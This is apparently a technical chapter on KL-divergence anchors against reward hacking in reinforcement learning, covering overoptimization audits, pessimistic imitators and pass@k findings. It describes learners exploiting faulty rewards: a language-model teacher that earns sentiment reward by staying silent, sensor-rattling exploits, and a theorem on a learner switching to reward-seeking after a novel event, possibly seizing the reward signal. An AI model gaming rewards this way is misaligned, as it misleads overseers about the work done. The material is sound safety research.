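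### Auditing the true reward as the KL grows

Engineers can apply these results by plotting an *overoptimization curve*, which shows the proxy reward and the true reward against the KL from the reference policy. They save a checkpoint each time the KL per attempt doubles, and people measure the true reward on new attempts from each checkpoint. Plotting against KL instead of training steps makes runs with different anchor strengths easier to compare. The reference policy is the first point on the curve and should have the largest sample, because every later result has to beat it.

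Auditors need larger samples than people tend to expect. If the reference succeeds on 80% of attempts, they need about 450 attempts from it and 450 from the learner to have an 80% chance of detecting that the learner's success rate has fallen to 72%. Auditors shouldn't know which checkpoint produced an attempt, and they should judge the result itself, not a sensor reading.

A random sample will usually miss a rare but extreme exploit, so auditors should also inspect the attempts with the highest proxy rewards. They should leave these attempts out of the average to avoid distorting it. Engineers can log the share of total proxy reward that comes from the top 1% of attempts. If that share rises while the KL stays flat, the reward may have a heavy tail.

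The same audits show whether the proxy still tracks the true reward. In all of Laidlaw and colleagues' test cases, the two rewards were correlated on the reference policy's behavior, but the correlation broke down once a learner had exploited the proxy. Engineers can recompute the correlation at each checkpoint from that checkpoint's attempts. A lower correlation is a good reason to read the attempts where the two rewards disagree most, but it isn't proof of exploitation, because the correlation also falls when nearly every attempt succeeds and little variation remains.

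A learner that acts over many steps can drift into new states even while the KL between its action choices and the reference's stays low. Engineers can train a classifier to tell the learner's states from the reference's, as the occupancy penalty does, and show auditors the states it most confidently identifies as the learner's. When a verifier checks the answers, auditors should concentrate on those it accepts and group the errors by type. Engineers should first fix errors that recur across many tasks.

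If engineers repair the reward using an audited attempt, that attempt is no longer independent evidence that the repair worked. They should split the audits at random, using one part for repairs and the other only for measurement. They also have to set the stopping rule before training starts, and the rule should compare the true reward with both its best value so far and the reference policy's true reward.

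## Why closeness to an imitation is not closeness to the demonstrator

The audits in the previous section compare the learner with the reference policy. But the designers trust the demonstrator, and the reference policy is only a model of the demonstrator. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a KL penalty can fail because it uses a model in place of the demonstrator, even when the model is as good as the data allow.

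### The missing triangle inequality

KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, which guarantees, for example, that two towns each within 5 km of a third are within 10 km of each other.

Suppose that 98 recordings pass through a state and the person presses the lever in all of them, so the smoothed clone lifts with probability 1%. Suppose also that the person would never lift, because lifting breaks this latch. The demonstrator's divergence from the clone is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01, so the cloning has gone well. Now let a learner lift half of the time. Its divergence from the clone is

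$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 1.6$$

Suppose a learner sometimes takes an action that the clone gives some probability but the demonstrator never takes, and that the learner's KL divergence from the clone is about 1.6 *nats*, the units of KL with natural logarithms. At β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.08, which a small false reward can outweigh, while the learner's divergence from the demonstrator is infinite. As Cohen and colleagues point out, even a learner identical to the clone, whose penalty is zero, is infinitely far from the demonstrator.

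The gap between the two divergences has an exact form:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{demonstrator}}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{demonstrator}}(a \mid s)}\right]$$

The penalty limits only the first term on the right. The second term measures how much more probability the clone gives to the learner's actions than the demonstrator does. Cloning does little to keep this term small because it tests the clone on the demonstrator's actions. A learner with a faulty reward will move toward actions that the clone makes too probable if that reward is high for them.

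### A theorem about new situations

The main theorem shows that even the most careful imitator anyone has defined can't keep the probability of such actions close to zero in new situations.

This imitator considers every computer program that could have produced the recorded actions. A program's initial weight halves with each extra bit of length, so simpler explanations count for more. The imitator then reweights the programs by how well they predicted the recordings, and takes the weighted average of their predictions as its own. This method, called Solomonoff induction, is a mathematical ideal that no computer can run exactly.

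Suppose the corridor lights were on in every recording. One program presses the lever, and another presses it until the lights first go out and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. Both predicted every recorded action equally well, so the recordings are no evidence for one over the other. The second program has less weight because it is longer, but it still has some.

The proof makes this general:

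1. Take any program that imitates the demonstrator, and build a twin that behaves identically until some unprecedented event $E$ happens. After that, the twin searches for a policy that earns more than a chosen value $v$, and follows it.
2. Writing $K$ for the length in bits of the shortest program that describes something, the twin is longer than the original by at most $\Delta = K(E) + K(U) + K(v\xi) + d$. Here $U$ is the reward function, $\xi$ is the probability that the imitator's model gave to the history so far, and $d$ is a constant for the search code.
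3. The twin therefore starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight. The two make the same predictions until $E$ happens, so the ratio doesn't change.
4. Every program has a twin, so the twins together hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight. Whatever the reward-seeking policy does after $E$, the imitator gives it at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the policy itself does.
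5. A learner that adopts this policy after $E$ therefore has a divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. That is the total for the rest of its life.

If Δ were 30 bits, the total would be about 21 nats. Spread over 10,000 further steps, that is 0.002 nats per step. (The printed theorem divides by log 2 where the derivation multiplies, which only makes the limit looser.)

Reward-seeking behavior counts as simple here even if the plan is elaborate, because the program only has to contain the instruction to search for a plan. The program's length doesn't depend on how long the search takes.

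The term $K(v\xi)$ is harder to interpret, as the paper acknowledges, but it can be estimated roughly because $v$ can be adjusted to make the product a simple number. For a history that takes a billion bits to encode, about 40 bits should be enough for a policy that earns at least half of the best achievable reward. Each halving of the permitted shortfall adds about one bit. So Δ could easily exceed 30 bits, and the theorem doesn't rule out that a tight budget could still give protection.

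The learner can also imitate the demonstrator until something new happens, which uses almost none of its KL budget, and then use the rest to switch to a different policy. This works whenever earning the reward doesn't require urgent action.

This matters only if near-maximal reward is undesirable, as it is for the rewards Cohen and colleagues have in mind. One example is a reward that a capable learner could maximize permanently only by taking control of the reward signal from people. Their argument doesn't need the heavy-tailed reward error that Kwa and colleagues' argument requires, because the weakness is in the reference policy.

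### Why more demonstrations barely raise the limit

The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in the part of Δ that describes the reward or the search code. Adding demonstrations mainly increases $K(E)$, because simple events are no longer new once they have been recorded. If some demonstrations include a dark corridor, the twin has to wait for a different event that none of them include, perhaps the first door with a round handle.

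Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, such as the logarithm of the number of steps or the logarithm of that logarithm. The proof uses the event "step number $T$ arrives". Some huge numbers, such as ten to the power of a billion, have short descriptions, so however long the recordings are, some later step has a number that is simple to describe.

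That step may lie far beyond any robot's working life, so the proposition doesn't show that a simple new event will happen soon. The paper's practical case rests on experience with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The counting clone is a small example of the same contrast. In a state where the person always presses, each tenfold increase in recordings adds about 2.3 nats to the divergence from the clone of a policy that always lifts. The same increase adds nothing in a state that doesn't appear in any recording.

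This is compatible with the result in *Demonstration-Regularized RL* that more demonstrations reduce how much a strong anchor can hurt performance. Having more demonstrations does not make a weak anchor safe.

Clones can also have the opposite fault of being falsely certain in situations the demonstrations don't cover. The remedy is an anchor that almost disappears in those situations. This helps when the reward is sound, but when the reward is faulty, it leaves the learner free to exploit it where no demonstration shows what to do.

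### Total variation distance does worse

Unlike KL, *total variation distance* obeys the triangle inequality. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. But a limit of 0.1 on this distance lets the learner rattle the hinge sensor in 10% of attempts, even if the reference is a perfect copy of a person who never would. Any finite KL limit would forbid this.

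Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, the learner makes an action more likely than the reference does only if that action maximizes the proxy reward. If it had raised the probability of any other action, it could move a little of that probability to a maximizing action and get more reward without increasing its distance from the reference. The learner therefore uses all of its permitted deviation on the behavior that designers using an anchor fear most. Cohen and colleagues object to the imitator, not to the use of KL.

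### A teacher that learned to say nothing

An experiment tested whether anything similar happens in practice by training a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model trained to predict text, was the reference policy and also wrote the student's replies. After each reply, a small classifier scored how positive the student sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

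A fixed penalty per token proved hard to tune. Either the reward outweighed it once the learner had found a good strategy, or it was so strong that learning never started. The experiments therefore gave the learner a total KL budget for each conversation, and the policy determined how much of the remainder to use on the next token. The budget rose gradually from zero to 10 or 20 nats. Three experiments used 20 nats and four used 10, but one of the four was discarded because the learner had earned much less reward than in the others.

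The learner's strategy was to say nothing. A silent teacher tends to get a silent student, and the classifier gives an empty reply a neutral 0.5. Empty replies are short, so many fit into one conversation. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the learner used much of it early to establish the silence, which then continued with little additional KL divergence. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. With 10 nats, it often achieved silence but could not guarantee it.

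GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, then compared pairs of transcripts. The percentages show how often it preferred the more heavily optimized teacher:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against the reference | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against the reference | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The effect did not weaken in longer conversations. Doubling the length to 512 tokens while keeping the same total KL budget halved the KL per token, but the share of silent replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20. The average KL per token can therefore be small even when the learner has permanently changed its behavior.

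The authors also argue that the learner had moved further from human behavior than from the model. If a learner always does something that the reference does in only one of 22,000 conversations, its divergence from the reference is about 10 nats. They doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. This is plausible, but it is a guess about Mixtral's training data, which may also contain blank dialogue templates and damaged transcripts.

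Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't confirm the theorem. Both the reference model and the training were too weak to show the predicted failure in full. The experiment shows a learner using a modest KL budget to steer an imitator into simple behavior that earns a high reward. It doesn't show that reward-maximizing behavior is simple because it maximizes reward, since the behavior here was silence, which is simple and happens to earn a high reward. The experiment also used only one reference model, so it can't test the claim about more demonstrations.

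### How far the assumptions hold

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) passed peer review and appeared at a conference on uncertainty in AI. The relevance of its theorem still depends on how closely real systems resemble the imitator and learner in the theorem.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence on both in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small language models from scratch on nine million puzzle games played by a Bayesian program. In these games, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the rule has changed and only another tool works. After the key failed once, an ideal Bayesian would switch tools 21% of the time, and the model did so 22% of the time. After two failures, the figures were 57% and 56%. The model's choices depended less on the evidence for rules it had rarely seen.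 So a trained network can hedge much like a Bayesian imitator, at least in a small artificial world whose rules it has practiced. The tests didn't include events outside the training data.

The same experiments suggest that today's learners would often miss the strategy in the theorem. The models trained on groups of attempts at the same problem, and they could learn the new action from a group only if at least one attempt used it and succeeded. A run with about 35 such groups had an even chance of learning it. When the right switch appeared in at most one in 232 decisions in the original games, none of 90 runs learned it. At the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned it with four to eight times the training budget.

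Suppose an exploit earns reward only when complete, and the reference produces it with probability $e^{-10}$. Seeing it 35 times would take about 770,000 attempts, or 17 billion if the probability were $e^{-20}$. The threshold of 35 comes from one puzzle world, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why a policy can incur a small KL penalty and still be very hard to find by sampling. The silent teacher had an easier search because each empty reply earned reward on its own. The difficulty of sampling an exploit offers less protection as training budgets grow, and a learner that can plan doesn't need to find the strategy by chance.

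Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also found that success spread across rules. Runs usually learned to switch on all nine tested rules or on none. In one run, the learner never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. If exploits spread in the same way, searching the training attempts for them will miss some of the places they later appear. The default runs used no KL penalty. With a strong penalty, a run needed about one and a half times as many successful groups, so the penalty delayed the discovery of a rare action but didn't prevent it.

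The whole-lifetime budget also depends on the imitator's memory. Suppose an imitator conditions only on the current state and gives some act a 1% probability at each of 50 steps. A learner that performs the act every time accumulates 50 × 4.6 = 230 nats. An imitator that conditions on the whole history might instead give a 1% probability to the hypothesis that this demonstrator *always* performs the act. After a few repetitions it gives further ones a higher probability, and the total is at most 4.6 nats. The argument therefore applies more directly to language models, which condition on their own earlier text, than to robot clones that condition only on the present state.

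Replacing the budget with an ordinary penalty doesn't remove the problem. With β = 0.05, a switch with a divergence of 21 nats lowers the learner's score once, by about 1, while the false reward can continue for as long as the task lasts.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* questions whether new situations favor the learner. If past rewards are a good enough guide to the reward in a new situation, past behavior may be a good enough guide to normal behavior there. Another commenter replies that a reward often extends further than past behavior does, because winning at chess or curing malaria is recognizable even when the steps that led to it are unlike anything a person would do. The reply seems right for rewards that a sensor or a program computes, since these give a score in any situation, sensible or not. A reward model learned from people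 also has to extrapolate, though its mistakes would give the learner something else to exploit.

The same discussion compares the silent teacher to *adversarial examples*, images changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. One commenter suggests, as an untested idea, checking that the learner's output looks normal at several scales, for example in a summary of the conversation as well as token by token. A summary reading "the teacher said nothing" would stand out.

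### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference policy with the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator acts only as far as all plausible models of the demonstrator agree, by giving each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

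| | Press | Lift | Rattle sensor | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | – |
| Model B | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | – |
| Model C | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | – |
| Average of the three | 0.883 | 0.100 | 0.017 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

With the average as the reference, a learner that always rattles the sensor has a divergence of 4.1 nats. With the pessimistic imitator, the divergence is infinite. If the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, and so

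$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{pessimist}}) \ge \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{demonstrator}})$$

Any KL limit relative to the pessimist is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the demonstrator, a guarantee that an ordinary clone lacks. The learner must also be allowed to ask for help instead of acting, since the pessimist may assign zero probability to every action in some states.

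A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a setting. The true demonstrator stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, where $w$ is its initial weight. A smaller α is safer but leads to more questions.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* tests the imitator on an invented travel agency with three clients and about half a million possible demonstrators. Clients leave if their restaurant recommendations stop matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator queried the demonstrator about 487 times per run, and no client left. Only three in eight steps call for a recommendation, so it queried the demonstrator on about 4% of the steps that required one.

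The theoretical guarantee is far weaker. The cubes of the asking probabilities provably have a finite sum, so questions become rarer, though they may never stop. With the example's settings and equal initial weights, the upper bound on that sum is about $10^{50}$, which is too large to limit how many questions are asked in 32,768 steps.

The guarantee also requires the true demonstrator to be among the candidates. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, an online post about this kind of imitator, defends this assumption by arguing that the imitator can be larger than the person it models. That answers the objection about size, but a large network trained on limited recordings may still not represent the person exactly. The 2021 paper acknowledges that the assumption is unrealistic in many settings. It also has no general method for choosing α, which depends on the unknown $w$.

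No one knows how to compute a good approximation either. Separately trained networks could stand in for the plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the networks may all leave out the same possibility. The worry seems justified, since the networks in Rudner and colleagues' ensembles agreed in some regions without data when they should have disagreed.

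Frequent questions could make the method impractical for text. If the plausible models leave 5% of the probability unassigned at each token, the imitator completes a 200-token answer without asking a question only about once in 28,500 attempts. If they leave 0.1% unassigned, it does so 82% of the time.

Asking for help can also protect a learner that pursues reward directly. The imitator's predecessor was a reinforcement learner that deferred to a mentor less and less often, described in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner can approach high reward even when some mistakes are permanent, while asking a mentor on a share of steps that falls toward zero. This learner has to transfer what it learns between similar states,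 so the result is less useful in situations unlike any it has seen before.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a method that engineers can run today. The method draws an answer from one of several models at random, and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities the models give it, divided by the average of all the models' probabilities for it. After $R$ rejections, the method abstains. The chance of an unsafe answer is then at most $R$ times the average chance for the $s$ safest models, even if the other models are malicious and nobody knows which ones they are.

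With $s = 1$ and $R = 1$, this reproduces the last row of the table, with abstention in place of asking. Allowing three rounds cuts abstention from 20% to 0.8% but triples the limit on risk. The method needs only samples and probabilities, which language models can supply. However, the guarantee covers one prompt at a time, so risk can build up over a long task. Kalai and colleagues also warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little in the answers they give, in which case the method mostly abstains. They use it to filter finished models' answers and do not test it as an anchor during reinforcement learning.

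## How the anchor limits improvement over the demonstrator

An imitator that asks for help is a safer reference policy, but it stays closer to what the demonstrator does. To do better than the demonstrator, a learner has to depart from the demonstrations somewhere, and each kind of anchor restricts those departures differently.

### When a better action overtakes the usual one

Under a KL penalty, an action that the reference never takes stays excluded whatever it earns. Any other better action becomes more likely than the usual one only if

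$$r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{usual}} > \beta \ln \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{usual})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{better})}$$

For the clone in the faulty-sensor example, which presses with probability 0.90 and lifts with probability 0.099, a gain of 1 requires a β below about 0.45. Rarer actions need a weaker anchor:

| Clone's probability of the better action | β must be below | Average attempts before the clone tries it |
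|---|---|---|
| 0.099 | 0.45 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.15 | 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.07 | 1 million |

From the first row to the last, β has to fall only about sixfold, but the clone takes 100,000 times as long to try the action. So the learner's main difficulty with a very rare action is usually finding it.

Adding demonstrations of the usual action only slowly increases the reward advantage another action needs to overtake it. If the reference policy is the smoothed clone from *Demonstration-Regularized RL*, trained on 1,000 demonstrations that all show pressing, lifting still becomes more likely than pressing when β is below about 0.14.

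The logarithms in the KL penalty add up over a task. If a better route takes 20 unusual actions, each one-ninth as likely as the usual one, a reward gain of 1 outweighs the penalty only when β is below about 0.023.

### The most that a given divergence allows

The KL divergence also caps improvement directly, whatever the value of β. If every return lies between 0 and $R$, the average returns of two policies differ by at most $R$ times their total variation distance. By Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so

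$$\text{improvement} \le R\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{2}}$$

where KL is the divergence per attempt. A KL of 0.02 allows an improvement of at most 0.1$R$, and a KL of 0.5 allows at most 0.5$R$. At a KL of 2 or more, the bound no longer restricts anything. The same bound applies to losses of true reward, so a small divergence limits the damage and the improvement equally.

For a task that the robot either completes or fails, the exact limit depends on how good the clone is:

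| KL per attempt | Pinsker limit on the gain | Best success rate, 55% clone | Best success rate, 1% clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 points | 65% | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 50 points | 98% | 22% |
| 2 | None | 100% | 58% |

At the two smaller divergences, the learner with the weak clone can gain less than the other one, although it has more to learn.

The bound also implies a limit that depends on β. At the optimum, the penalty can't exceed the gain, because the learner would otherwise score higher by copying the reference. Combining this with Pinsker's inequality limits the gain to $R^2/(2\beta)$. With returns between 0 and 1, β = 2 allows a gain of at most 0.25. When β is 0.5 or less, the formula gives 1 or more, which doesn't restrict the gain because returns can't rise by more than 1. Engineers usually train language models with β far below 0.5.

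### Where the demonstrator errs

A permanent imitation loss makes the learner compromise between the demonstrated action and the best one. Suppose the person turns the lever by 20 degrees, but 30 degrees works best. If the critic's estimate falls with the squared distance from 30, and an equally weighted imitation loss grows with the squared distance from 20, the learner settles at 25 degrees. Doubling the weight of the imitation loss moves it to about 23. More practice makes the critic more accurate but doesn't remove the compromise. The loss has this effect only in and near the recorded states, which helps explain how DQfD could still beat the best demonstration on 14 games.

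Advantage weighting can't reinforce an action that nobody has tried, but it can beat every recording by combining them. Suppose one person reaches the lever in 20 steps and opens the door in another 35, while a second person takes 30 and 25. Both recordings last 55 steps. If both pass through the same state at the lever, a learner with a good critic can combine the faster part of each and finish in 45. It would have to try something new during practice to finish in 40.

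### Go with and without human games

The best-known evidence that human examples can limit a learner comes from Go. AlphaGo, which first learned from human games, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. In October 2017, DeepMind's paper *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee.

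AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and a better learning algorithm, so the score exaggerates the effect of the human games. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used the same kind of network and algorithm as Zero, though it started from human games and used some hand-built features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against Master. DeepMind also trained a network of Zero's design on human games alone. It predicted professional moves better than the self-taught network, but the self-taught network was playing better Go within a day.

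None of this tests an anchor, because no KL penalty held AlphaGo to human play. A network trained on human games suggested moves to a search program, and each suggestion had less influence the more often the search examined that move. In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo played a move that it estimated a human would choose about once in 10,000 times. It could use search to evaluate such a move before playing it. Go also has an exact reward and a perfect simulator, in which Zero played millions of games. A robot learning to open doors has none of these advantages, so starting without demonstrations is a much worse choice for it.

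### Do language models get beyond their starting point?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model to do anything that its "base" model couldn't. Most of them measure *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 5% of the time and another 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. Averaged over the two problems, its pass@1 has risen from 3% to 45%, but its pass@256 has fallen from 96% to 50%.

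Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at $k$ = 128. In a controlled run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The paper concludes that current training makes a base model's existing solutions more likely and adds no new ones.

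Those controlled runs had no KL penalty, so an anchor can't have caused the limit. Adding a penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128. In theory, such a weak penalty should hardly matter. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, it would keep a correct answer from becoming more likely than a wrong one only if the base model made the correct one $e^{1000}$ times rarer. The drop probably came from how the penalty changed the course of training, and a result from a single coefficient is weak evidence that anchors narrow a model's range.

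Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* how the starting model can limit improvement by itself. GRPO compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all of them fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has only a 0.8% chance of at least one success in a group of eight.

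The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that pass@k counts lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME, a mathematics competition that many of these papers use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer to a given problem. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. Another language model judged the reasoning, and they checked that model's reliability by hand. On that measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every $k$ up to 1,024.

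Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection that correct answers might be guesses, so they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also found the same pattern in programming, where passing every test by guessing is nearly impossible. Their hand-checked samples were small, but guessing is unlikely to account for the whole effect.

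The theory in Wen and colleagues' paper doesn't settle the dispute either. They prove that training favors correct reasoning if it leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. Suppose correct reasoning gets the right answer 90% of the time, faulty reasoning gets it 30% of the time, and half of a model's attempts reason correctly. With a reward of 1 for each right answer, the average reward is 0.6, so correct reasoning earns 0.3 more than average and faulty reasoning 0.3 less. But if the model never reasons correctly about a problem, training has no correct reasoning to reinforce.

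Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, counted which problems models gained and lost. Four of them had also worked on ProRL, a long training recipe whose developers had argued that it expands what models can solve. With up to 16,384 attempts per question, the later ProRL model compared with its base model as follows:

| Solved by | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both models | 2,388 |
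| Only the trained model | 48 |
| Only the base model | 175 |
| Neither | 793 |

Losses exceeded gains for all eight trained models examined. Of ProRL's 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, so the expansion is real but small. Some gains were also temporary. In another training run, the model solved more problems on two benchmarks partway through than at the start, and fewer by the end.

These counts have a margin of error. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1%, and at very large $k$ even a rare mistake by the verifier can make a problem look solved.

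Training still greatly improved first-attempt accuracy on problems the base model could already solve given enough attempts. On hard graph-coloring puzzles, ProRL answered 96% correctly on the first attempt and the base model 12%, although both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but averaged only 23.5% with a single attempt. Trained models also often remain well below the limit set by the base model. In Yue and colleagues' runs, the trained models' pass@1 was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

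The evidence suggests that improvement has a soft limit, set by which answers the starting model is likely to produce. Language models give every token some probability, so any finite answer is possible, but training can't reinforce an answer the model never samples. Most of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about much larger training runs.

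### Telling the two limits apart

A learner that has stopped improving may be limited by its anchor or its starting policy. Engineers can find out which by varying the two separately. They train from the clone with and without the anchor, then do the same from a copy of the clone that has been taught the better action with a few extra demonstrations. In both anchored runs, the KL penalty is measured against the original clone.

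In the worn-latch example, pressing opens the door half the time and lifting always opens it. The table shows how often the learner would lift after 10,000 attempts in two cases, assuming training settles by then. The taught copy starts by lifting half the time.

| Run | Clone lifts 1 time in 10, β = 0.3 | Clone lifts 1 time in a million, β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| From the clone, anchored | 37% | Almost never |
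| From the clone, no anchor | Nearly always | Almost never |
| From the taught copy, anchored | 37% | 95% |
| From the taught copy, no anchor | Nearly always | Nearly always |

When the action is common and the anchor is strong, removing the anchor helps, but teaching the learner to lift doesn't, because the penalty pulls it back to 37%. Removing the anchor doesn't help when the action is rare and the anchor is weak, because there is a 99% chance that the clone never lifts in 10,000 attempts. In that case, once the learner has been taught to lift, it keeps lifting despite the penalty. If neither change helps, the cause is something else, perhaps the critic or the size of the network.

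The comparison has to use the true reward, or an exploit would look like progress.

Someone has to know the better action to teach it. An easier check is to have the clone attempt each task several hundred times and look at its best attempts. If those attempts succeed by a method that the anchored learner rarely uses, the starting policy isn't the obstacle.

### When the reference policy is weak

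In some tasks, no anchor strength works well. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, point out that staying close to a poor reference policy limits the learner's performance, while lowering β lets it exploit the faulty reward. They attribute the success of Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties partly to reasonably good reference policies. Even with those policies, the chi-squared penalty on states and actions captured only 11% of the possible gain in the pandemic simulator.

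They instead repair the reward. In each round, they train a learner on the current reward, and a judge compares its attempts with the reference's. A network then learns a correction to add to the reward. Where the original reward ranked two attempts wrongly, the method is biased toward lowering the reward for the worse attempt and leaving the reward for the better one unchanged.

The direction of the correction matters in a small grid world where the learner should water every tomato but can earn false reward by standing at a sprinkler, which makes dry tomatoes look watered. The reference policy waters only a few tomatoes. With an ordinary preference loss, the correction raised the reward along the reference policy's route. This in effect anchored the learner to that route, and it ignored the other tomatoes. Lowering the reward for the sprinkler instead left the learner free to explore everywhere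 else.

Learners trained with the repaired rewards beat the reference policy in the grid world and in the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators. In every environment except traffic, the method was significantly better at some stage than each alternative, including the best of Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties. Updating the penalized learners' reference every round didn't help them much. The method worked about as well with a randomly initialized reference policy, because it uses the reference only for comparison and doesn't hold the learner near it.

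These results depend on a lot of good feedback. A program with access to the true reward made 361 to 6,241 comparisons per round. The initial reward also has to contain some useful information, since the method failed in the grid world when it started from a random reward. In the glucose simulator, the learner had no penalty constraining it and eventually got worse when trained for much longer on the repaired reward.

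### Raising the limit

In the faulty-sensor example from the section on anchor strength, the true reward is 1 for pressing, 2 for lifting and 0 for rattling the sensor, but the sensor reports a reward of 6 for rattling. The clone presses 90% of the time, lifts 9.9% and rattles 0.1%.

| Change | How often the learner rattles | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| None, with β = 1.5 | 2.5% | 1.15 |
| Lower β to 1 | 11% | 1.09 |
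| Reset the reference once, after training settles | 38% | 0.80 |
| Mix 10% random actions into the reference | 47% | 0.65 |
| Add demonstrations until the clone lifts about half of the time | 1.9% | 1.63 |
| Repair the sensor and lower β to 0.25 | Under 0.01% | 1.86 |

Lowering β, decaying it or resetting the reference reduces the penalty for every departure from the demonstrator, including the exploit. Adding random actions does the most harm here because it makes the exploit, rattling, over 30 times as likely under the reference. Posterior cloning is more selective because it adds noise only where the recordings leave the demonstrator's choice uncertain, but it can still make an exploit more likely. These changes are reasonable when the designers trust the reward.

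New demonstrations raise the probability of the behavior people chose to demonstrate, but the anchor restrains all other behavior as strongly as before. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions had a higher pass@$k$ than its base model at every $k$ they tested. Wu and colleagues compared supervised training with reinforcement learning, using the same base model and dataset. On one benchmark, reinforcement learning had the higher pass@1 (40.8% against 36.0%), but supervised training had the higher pass@256 (66.9% against 55.2%).

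In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues found problems at the edge of a model's ability, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then ran reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The method turned 226 of the base models' 538 failures into successes, but it also made the models fail on 38 problems that the base models had solved.

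The size of that gain is uncertain. One of the five models solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt in these tests, although its developer, DeepSeek, had reported about 86%. The tests probably cut off or misread many answers, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to finish answers in a form the tests accepted.

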